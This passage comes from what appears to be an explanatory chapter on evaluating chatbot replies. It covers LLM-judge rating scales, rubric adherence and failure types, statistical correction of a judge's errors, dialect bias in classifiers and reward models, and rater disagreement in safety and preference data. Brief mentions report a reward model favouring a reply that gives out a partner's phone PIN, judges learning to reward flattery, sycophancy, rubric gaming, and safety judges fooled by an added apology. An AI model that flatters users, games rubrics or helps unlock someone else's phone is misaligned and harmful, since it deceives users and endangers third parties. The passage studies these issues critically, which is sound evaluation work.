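| 0 to 5 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The paper recommends 0 to 5 as the best scale overall, but the differences between scales are small, and their ranking changes on MT-Bench, where 25 items are too few to show which is best. A developer should check a judge on the same scale they will use it with.

The judges' inconsistency with themselves is more worrying. When each judge rated the same items on the three scales, agreement between its ratings averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. For Mistral's small model, agreement on MT-Bench was 0.48. The judges used random sampling, so some of this variation would probably have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

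People were more consistent than the judges on the MT-Bench answers. The average of 12 students had a reliability of 0.90, and the average of six judges had 0.63. Averaging more raters raises reliability, but by the Spearman-Brown formula six students would still have reached about 0.82. A single student would have reached only 0.43. On this evidence, people share a standard for the quality of open-ended answers, but it takes several of them to measure it well. The students may have been unusually alike, however, so a more varied group might agree less.

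### Does a rubric pin the meaning down?

A rubric is supposed to replace a vague word with several clearer ones. If it works, the judge's overall verdict should follow from its scores on the separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which it does "schematic adherence". They fit a regression that predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ from the criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

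$$\hat o_i=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j f_{ij},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(o_i-\hat o_i)^2}{\sum_i(o_i-\bar o)^2}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. The researchers also try a version with squares and products of the scores, and they take the higher $R^2$ as adherence. If a judge gave a reply top marks on every criterion and then preferred the other reply, adherence would fall.

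They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, with criteria for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

| Judge | Share of verdicts' variation explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10% to 13% |

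Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained part as a sign that judges depart from their rubric. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but the measure is harsh. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the kind of request, while the main regression uses one set of weights for all requests. A judge that followed the prompt and gave safety more weight in a medical question than in a request for a poem would get a lower adherence score. The study also tested older judges on one benchmark, so current ones may do better.

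High adherence doesn't prove that the rubric works either. A judge could form one overall impression and score every criterion to match, and those scores would then predict the verdict perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is expected, because a reply that gets the facts right is often complete too. But five criteria that nearly always rise and fall together provide little more information than one. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores a great deal but left the chatbots' ranking the same.

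A rubric can also be faulty before any judge uses it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine kinds of failure in a scheme called RIFT. A rubric for warmth could show all of them:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The reply feels warm." |
| Ungrounded verification | "The user will feel better", which the text can't confirm |
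| Several criteria in one | "The reply is kind, brief and accurate." |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about blaming the user |
| Misalignment | A point for citing a source |
| Rigidity | The reply must contain "I'm sorry" |
| Redundancy | Separate points for "kind" and "shows kindness" |
| Hackability | A point for every sympathetic phrase |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Most of the points for a greeting |

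Aich and colleagues examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. For 48 of them, they could compare the weights with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by five expert personas that GPT-5.5 played. In 10 of the 48, the criteria with more weight tended to be voted less essential. These are disagreements between human experts and a language model, and the humans may have been right in some of them.

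On average, a response could fail one criterion the panel considered essential, satisfy everything else, and keep up to 95% of the score, regardless of who was right about the order. The weighted sum of relevance, tone and ethics has the same weakness.

Aich and colleagues also damaged good rubrics on purpose and tried to identify the damage from 17 measurements, such as how relevant the criteria were. A simple classifier identified which of eight types of failure was present 75% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time from reading the rubrics. The classifier had an advantage because it used the change in the measurements from each undamaged original, which Claude never saw. A developer with a new rubric has no original to compare it with. Average relevance was also misleading, because it rose when several criteria were merged into one, even though merging made the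 rubric worse.

### Splitting a concept into clauses

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that a judge's agreement with human raters isn't enough, because both may make the same mistake. In one experiment it describes, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the speakers were. Their scores had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.35 with one another, but only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

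Pita's remedy is to split a concept into clauses, which are yes-or-no questions simple enough for a language model to answer from the text. The example is "care" in moral psychology:

- Does the text mention suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a being that can feel at stake, rather than just a bad mood?
- Does the writer take a moral stance on the suffering?

The model must quote the words that support each answer. A clinical report of an injury might pass the first two questions and fail the third. A stated rule then combines the answers. This rule can be a regression fitted to human labels, in which case a researcher compares its weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight falls on the first question, the evaluator is mostly detecting words about suffering, however often it agrees with people.

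To score warmth, a developer could ask whether the reply refers to this user's situation, expresses goodwill, and avoids blame. If a reply had to meet all three criteria, a stock "I totally understand" would fail the first, and the developer could see why.

This makes an evaluator easier to inspect, but Pita leaves the demonstration to a later paper. The model can still misread a clause, and a researcher who keeps rewriting clauses until the weights look right may end up with clauses that confirm the theory because they were written to. Pita accepts that a mistaken theory would produce a sound measure of the wrong thing. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which applies the method to a Portuguese model, adds that passing this test doesn't show that the scores predict anything or work for other groups of people.

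### Correcting a biased judge

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly testing them. Early studies mainly checked whether the judges' scores correlated with human ratings. This test of convergent validity works only if the human ratings are valid, but definitions and instructions in human evaluation often vary or are missing. They found similar problems in three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries at a time. One paper gave its judge a 1-to-3 scale, another left fluency undefined, and a third used "disfluency" for the low end of the scale, a word that also refers to a speech problem.

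Chehbouni and colleagues also note that small changes of wording, such as adding an apology to a harmful text, can mislead safety judges. They make a strong case against treating correlation as proof of validity, but a weaker one for avoiding judges, since a biased judge can still be useful if someone has measured its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how to do this with a formula from 1978 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

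Suppose the question is what share of a chatbot's replies are good. Call the true share θ. The judge accepts a fraction $q_1$ of the good replies (its sensitivity) and rejects a fraction $q_0$ of the bad ones (its specificity). Its approvals are the good replies it accepts plus the bad ones it fails to reject:

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

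Take a judge that accepts 96% of good replies but rejects only 25% of bad ones. These numbers are close to those in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a Singapore study in which 14 language models checked feedback on 366 faulty school programs. If the judge approves 85% of a chatbot's replies, then

$$\theta=\frac{0.85+0.25-1}{0.25+0.96-1}=\frac{0.10}{0.21}\approx 0.48$$

Out of 1,000 replies, about 476 are good, and the judge accepts 457 of them. It also accepts 393 of the 524 bad ones, for a total of 850. A dashboard would therefore show a score of 85% when only about 48% of the chatbot's replies are good.

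The correction is very sensitive to errors in its inputs. This judge would approve 75% of the replies if all of them were bad and 96% if all were good, so its approval rate can vary by only 21 points. If its specificity were 20%, the corrected share of good replies would be 31%, and if it were 30%, the share would be 58%. Even with 100 labeled bad replies, the estimate of specificity could easily be off by eight points.

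AICET reports that a related method, which models each judge's errors, estimated a model's quality to within 1.2 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, and rejecting any feedback that at least four judges had flagged cut this to 2.8. Modelling the judges' errors required five sets of human labels, which took about 200 hours of work.

### When human labels alone are better

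A developer who has to pay for human labels could use them to estimate θ directly and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two options for the same number of labels. They assume that running the judge costs almost nothing, so it can score an unlimited number of replies. With many labels, the corrected judge gives the more precise estimate when

$$\theta(1-\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0)+\theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

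The left side is the variance from human labels alone and the right side is the variance from the corrected judge, both multiplied by the number of labels. For the judge in the example, these are 0.25 and 2.64, so the corrected judge would need more than ten times as many human labels to be equally precise. With 500 labels, the margin of error would be about 4 points for human labels alone and 14 for the corrected judge.

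If a judge recognizes good and bad replies equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time on each for the correction to do better, and at 85% the correction does better only when about half the replies are good. At 90%, it does better when the true share of good replies is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. For warmth, where people's labels are at least as noisy as Arena votes, asking people may be the better use of the money.

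The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new replies as on the labeled ones. It still works if the share of good replies changes, but the judge might wrongly approve more bad replies from a new chatbot if they are longer or more confident. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long replies and then combining the results. Even a perfect correction fixes only the overall rate. It can't identify which of the 850 approved replies are bad, so it doesn't make the judge safe to use as a training reward.

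### When there is no agreed true label

All of this depends on comparing the judge with the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on each label or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. If the labels contain mistakes, the correction can make a good judge worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the error rates then reflect the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its correctness.

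For example, suppose a judge is always right, but people mislabel 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones at random. In a labeled set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, the judge will seem to have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If it then correctly approves 80% of a new chatbot's replies, the formula wrongly adjusts this to 87.5%.

Researchers can also correct for people's mistakes if they know how often people make them and the judge's mistakes are independent of people's. Independence is doubtful if a confident tone misleads both. Measuring how often people are wrong also requires a better source of truth than their own judgments. One may exist for a factual question, but for warmth there may be nothing beyond what people think.

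Suppose a judge calls 70% of replies warm. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 50% when measured against one group of users' labels, so the corrected rate is 50%. Another group understands the word differently. Against that group's labels, the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 60%, so the corrected rate is 75%. Both calculations are correct, so the developer can report both rates or choose whose meaning of "warm" the score should use.

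## Whose standards does an evaluator carry?

Every evaluator depends on decisions like whose meaning of "warm" to use, and often nobody writes them down.

| Evaluator | What its designers choose | Whose standards also enter |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic score | The words on a list, the weights, the cut-off for a pass | People who wrote the reference replies or labelled data for a ready-made classifier |
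| Trained metric or reward model | The raters, their instructions, the replies they see, and which raters to drop | The raters |
| LLM judge | The model, the rubric, the rating scale | People whose text and choices trained the model |

A heuristic score reflects its designers' bias, but the bias is visible. Anyone who reads the weighted sum of relevance, tone and ethics can see that relevance counts for half. Learning from people's ratings takes some decisions away from the designers, because nobody has to fix a weight for politeness. This only partly supports the argument that learned evaluators remove designer bias, because the raters' standards replace the designers' weights, and the designers still pick the raters and the questions.

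The result has been studied most for African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar and vocabulary.

### Labels on tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more often crowdworkers had called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

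Those correlations don't prove that the labels were unfair, because the tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect. The mistakes of classifiers trained on the labels are stronger evidence:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
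| Second collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the first classifier worked better on African American English. It made few mistakes there because nearly all of those tweets were labelled "offensive", and a classifier can score well on such data by flagging almost everything. Its error rate was 5.7% overall but 46.3% on the tweets not labelled offensive, so at least 87% of the tweets must have had that label.

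Sap and colleagues also tested how instructions affect ratings by having separate groups of crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. With ordinary instructions, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, by adding a few sentences, the designers changed the standard that a classifier would learn from these ratings.

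Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect consider the second sentence harmless.

### Did later evaluators do better?

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) compared six tools, including Perspective. On Perspective, the top fifth of tweets with no expressions from a dictionary of African American English scored at least 0.25, while the top fifth of tweets with at least one scored at least 0.55. Tweets with more of these expressions still tended to score higher after the researchers controlled for swearing and grammar.

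The two tools built on word lists, VADER and TextBlob, were less biased than the four learned ones, the opposite of what you'd expect from the argument for learning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both word-list tools measure sentiment and three of the learned ones measure toxicity. A list can also seem unbiased because it lacks the dialect's words. VADER gave a negativity score of 0 to all six of the paper's sample sentences.

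Word lists have biases too. TextBlob scored "You're white" as neutral and "You're black" as slightly negative. Detoxify Unbiased, a learned tool designed to reduce bias, did much worse, giving the same sentences toxicity scores of 0.25 and 0.89.

Reward models also have trouble with African American English, but the evidence is mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used published rules to convert the messages and replies in 1,843 preference pairs into the dialect. All 17 reward models they tested picked the preferred reply less often after the conversion, by an average of four percentage points. One model had correctly favored a refusal to reveal the PIN of a partner's phone, but after the conversion it favored a reply that supplied a PIN.

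All 17 models also scored the converted replies lower than the originals. Odd wording may explain some of this, since speakers of the dialect had rated similar conversions only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no user message before them, so they aren't a good test of chat replies either.

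It is also unclear which kind of English a reward model should prefer. When the user's message was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the dialect. Mire and colleagues consider this harmful, but they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Designers can't settle this without asking speakers of the dialect.

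An LLM judge can bring in similar biases even with a neutral rubric. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and crowdworkers' versions in mainstream English, on traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three rated the mainstream versions as more articulate, with moderate effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger.

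Many LLM judges compare replies this way, so the result is a reason to test them for dialect bias in the format they will use. It may not fully apply to replies, because the texts were tweets, and other versions of Llama showed smaller effects side by side. Naming the dialect had made Sap and colleagues' raters more lenient, but here it widened the side-by-side gap for two of the three models. An instruction that helps human raters may therefore worsen bias in an LLM judge.

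A metric can also penalize a dialect without using any ratings. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six language models it tested preferred continuations in mainstream English, even after text in African American English. Metrics that score a reply by its probability, as part of USR does, could therefore give lower scores to replies in the dialect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

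### Safe according to whom?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents chatbot safety ratings from 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. Each of them judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation.

Every rater answered 16 questions, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". The questions covered harm, bias and misinformation, but also political affiliation and promotion of brands or celebrities, so a rater could mark a reply unsafe for recommending a product. Aroyo and colleagues then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks are sensible, but the one for identical labels would also exclude anyone who sincerely found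 nothing unsafe.

The remaining 104 raters called just over 60% of replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. Their majority verdict differed from the label of the company's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would learn a much more lenient standard than one trained on the experts'. The experts also define the company's guidelines for raters, so their labels partly reflect company policy and aren't automatically right.

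Agreement within groups also varied with the raters' backgrounds, but the pattern depended on the measure. After a correction for chance, Latine raters agreed with one another the most. White raters were the most likely to give their own group's most common answer, and multiracial raters, a group of only 13, were the least likely. These figures describe agreement within each group, so they don't show that one group was stricter than another.

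### Changing the voters changes the winner

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers ranked the models from these ratings, then recalculated the ranking for parts of the sample.

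Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed considerably about the top ten. The topic also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7B did very well when people raised controversial issues but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Designers who choose the topics can therefore influence which model wins, even if others do the voting.

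Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. A panel of 100 American men tended to choose a model that suited the American public less well than the one chosen by a representative panel of the same size. A panel of 100 white Americans did slightly better than a representative one for the public as a whole but worse for people who were not white, which the average rating alone would not have shown.

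Even the model most popular with Americans had only a 45% chance of being a person's favorite among the models that answered, usually four. These models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date, but people's reasons for disagreeing probably haven't changed much. Nearly all participants wanted factual answers, and they rated the importance of qualities like this at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. When they were asked whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, their ratings averaged 54 and varied widely.

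The sample was broader than most but still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

### How 70% becomes 99.98%

In the earlier example, the vote was 70 to 30 for A ("Ask your boss which tasks can wait") over B ("Pack for it like a short trip"). A majority label records only that A won. A Bradley-Terry reward model preserves the split in its scores, but a chatbot trained on those scores may almost never produce B.

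Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out by how much. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the gap between the scores is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Putting that into the formula from the sycophancy example, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, gives

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

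With τ = 0.1, ideal training raises the 70 to 30 odds to the tenth power. If the original chatbot gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 99.98% of the time. With an 80 to 20 split, it would give A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, and lower values make the effect stronger.

The penalty does two jobs, keeping the chatbot close to its original behavior and keeping its replies varied. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own setting, β for closeness and α for variety. If $p_y$ is the share of people who prefer reply $y$, the ideal result for two replies is

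$$P_{\text{after}}(y)\propto P_{\text{before}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p_y^{1/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, this is ordinary training. When α is 1 and the original chatbot favors neither reply, the trained chatbot gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. In practice, quality fell when α was too high, so the researchers recommend an intermediate value. But a modest increase in α still leaves B rare. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the chatbot would give A 98.6% of the time.

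Matching the population isn't always desirable. If the 30 people who like B always want metaphors, a chatbot that always gives A pleases 70% of users. One that picks at random in proportion to the votes pleases only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, because many people get the reply meant for someone else. Variety helps more when a user can ask again or see several suggestions. Following the majority is also a good way to filter out random errors, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is thought to be random.

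### Reporting the split, or fitting one person

The simplest way to keep minority views is to report them. Reporting "60 safe, 38 unsafe, 6 unsure" is more useful than reporting "safe", and it takes no extra work from the raters. Aroyo and colleagues released every rater's answers, so other developers can apply their own rule, such as counting a reply as unsafe if a third of any group objects. Training on the results still requires a rule for turning the split into a number, but people can see and change that rule.

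A judge can also learn one person's taste. Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, used 48 stories, each with yes-or-no verdicts from three experts on five aspects of creativity. That makes 720 verdicts, each with a written explanation. One model learns to score a story twice, first knowing only which expert is judging and then after reading that expert's explanation. The difference is the "curiosity score":

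$$\text{curiosity}=f(\text{story, question, explanation})-f(\text{story, question, expert})$$

A second model receives the story, the question and this score, and predicts the expert's verdict. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement with the experts' verdicts (kappa) was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5, which was given one example from the same expert.

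These results may be inflated. The formula needs the expert's explanation, which normally exists only after the expert has reached a verdict. The paper's description of testing mentions the story and the question but no explanation, so it is unclear how the model calculates the score for a new story. If the model is given the explanation, its input already contains most of the answer. Kappa also rose to 0.51 on an aspect of creativity that the researchers left out of training, which should have been harder to judge. That aspect may be easier, since the ordinary model improved on it too.

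By Kumar and colleagues' own figures, 57% of GPT-5's "yes" verdicts were right, compared with 52% for the Qwen model, so their claim that GPT-5's were almost always wrong also needs correcting. GPT-5's main problem was that it gave too few "yes" verdicts. It gave one in only 26% of the cases where the expert did.

Even a sound personal judge would have drawbacks. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 576 verdicts at a time, and few users would provide close to their share of that number. A judge trained on the verdicts of someone who enjoys flattery would also learn to reward flattery.

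### Hidden and stated standards

Perspective's scores followed a different standard from its published one. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. But the instructions let raters apply the label if either part was true, so researchers who relied on the definition were measuring something broader.

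Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Many studies also set a cut-off, such as 0.7, above which a comment counted as toxic, often without reporting it.

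Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. After that, nobody will be able to rerun old studies that used it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, which will still allow comparisons. They also point out that Jigsaw published more about its tool than most competitors did, including evidence of bias, so Perspective's faults are better known than those of most competitors but not necessarily worse.

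HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers about health that OpenAI released in 2025, has a standard that outsiders can examine and dispute in detail. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for undesirable content. An LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets. A doctor who thinks a criterion is wrong for patients far from a hospital can change its points and recalculate the scores. The physicians' values still determine the result, and the judge can misapply their criteria.

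Published principles for model behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, cover far more situations in less detail. Readers can object to a principle or point to replies that break it, but they can't tell from the document how much each principle counts when a company scores replies in training. As with Perspective, the scoring may not match the published principles.

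What people say they value in general also predicts their choices poorly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants which qualities mattered to them, then asked after each conversation why they had chosen a reply. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. Someone who sincerely asks for short, practical advice may still prefer B when they see it.

Even a detailed rubric can miss what its writers didn't foresee. A rubric for the deadline message might give points for naming a task to postpone and for suggesting a talk with the boss. C ("Is this the third time this month?") would get nothing, because nobody thought to reward noticing a pattern. A reward model trained on many conversations might score C highly, but the score wouldn't show why. The model might have learned to favor questions, since replies that ended with a question mark got higher ratings in Kirk and colleagues' data.

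A developer who has both a rubric and a learned reward model can start with the replies they score differently. If a reply scores high with the reward model but low on the rubric, either the rubric lacks a criterion or the model has learned to reward something it shouldn't. Someone has to read the conversation to find out which.
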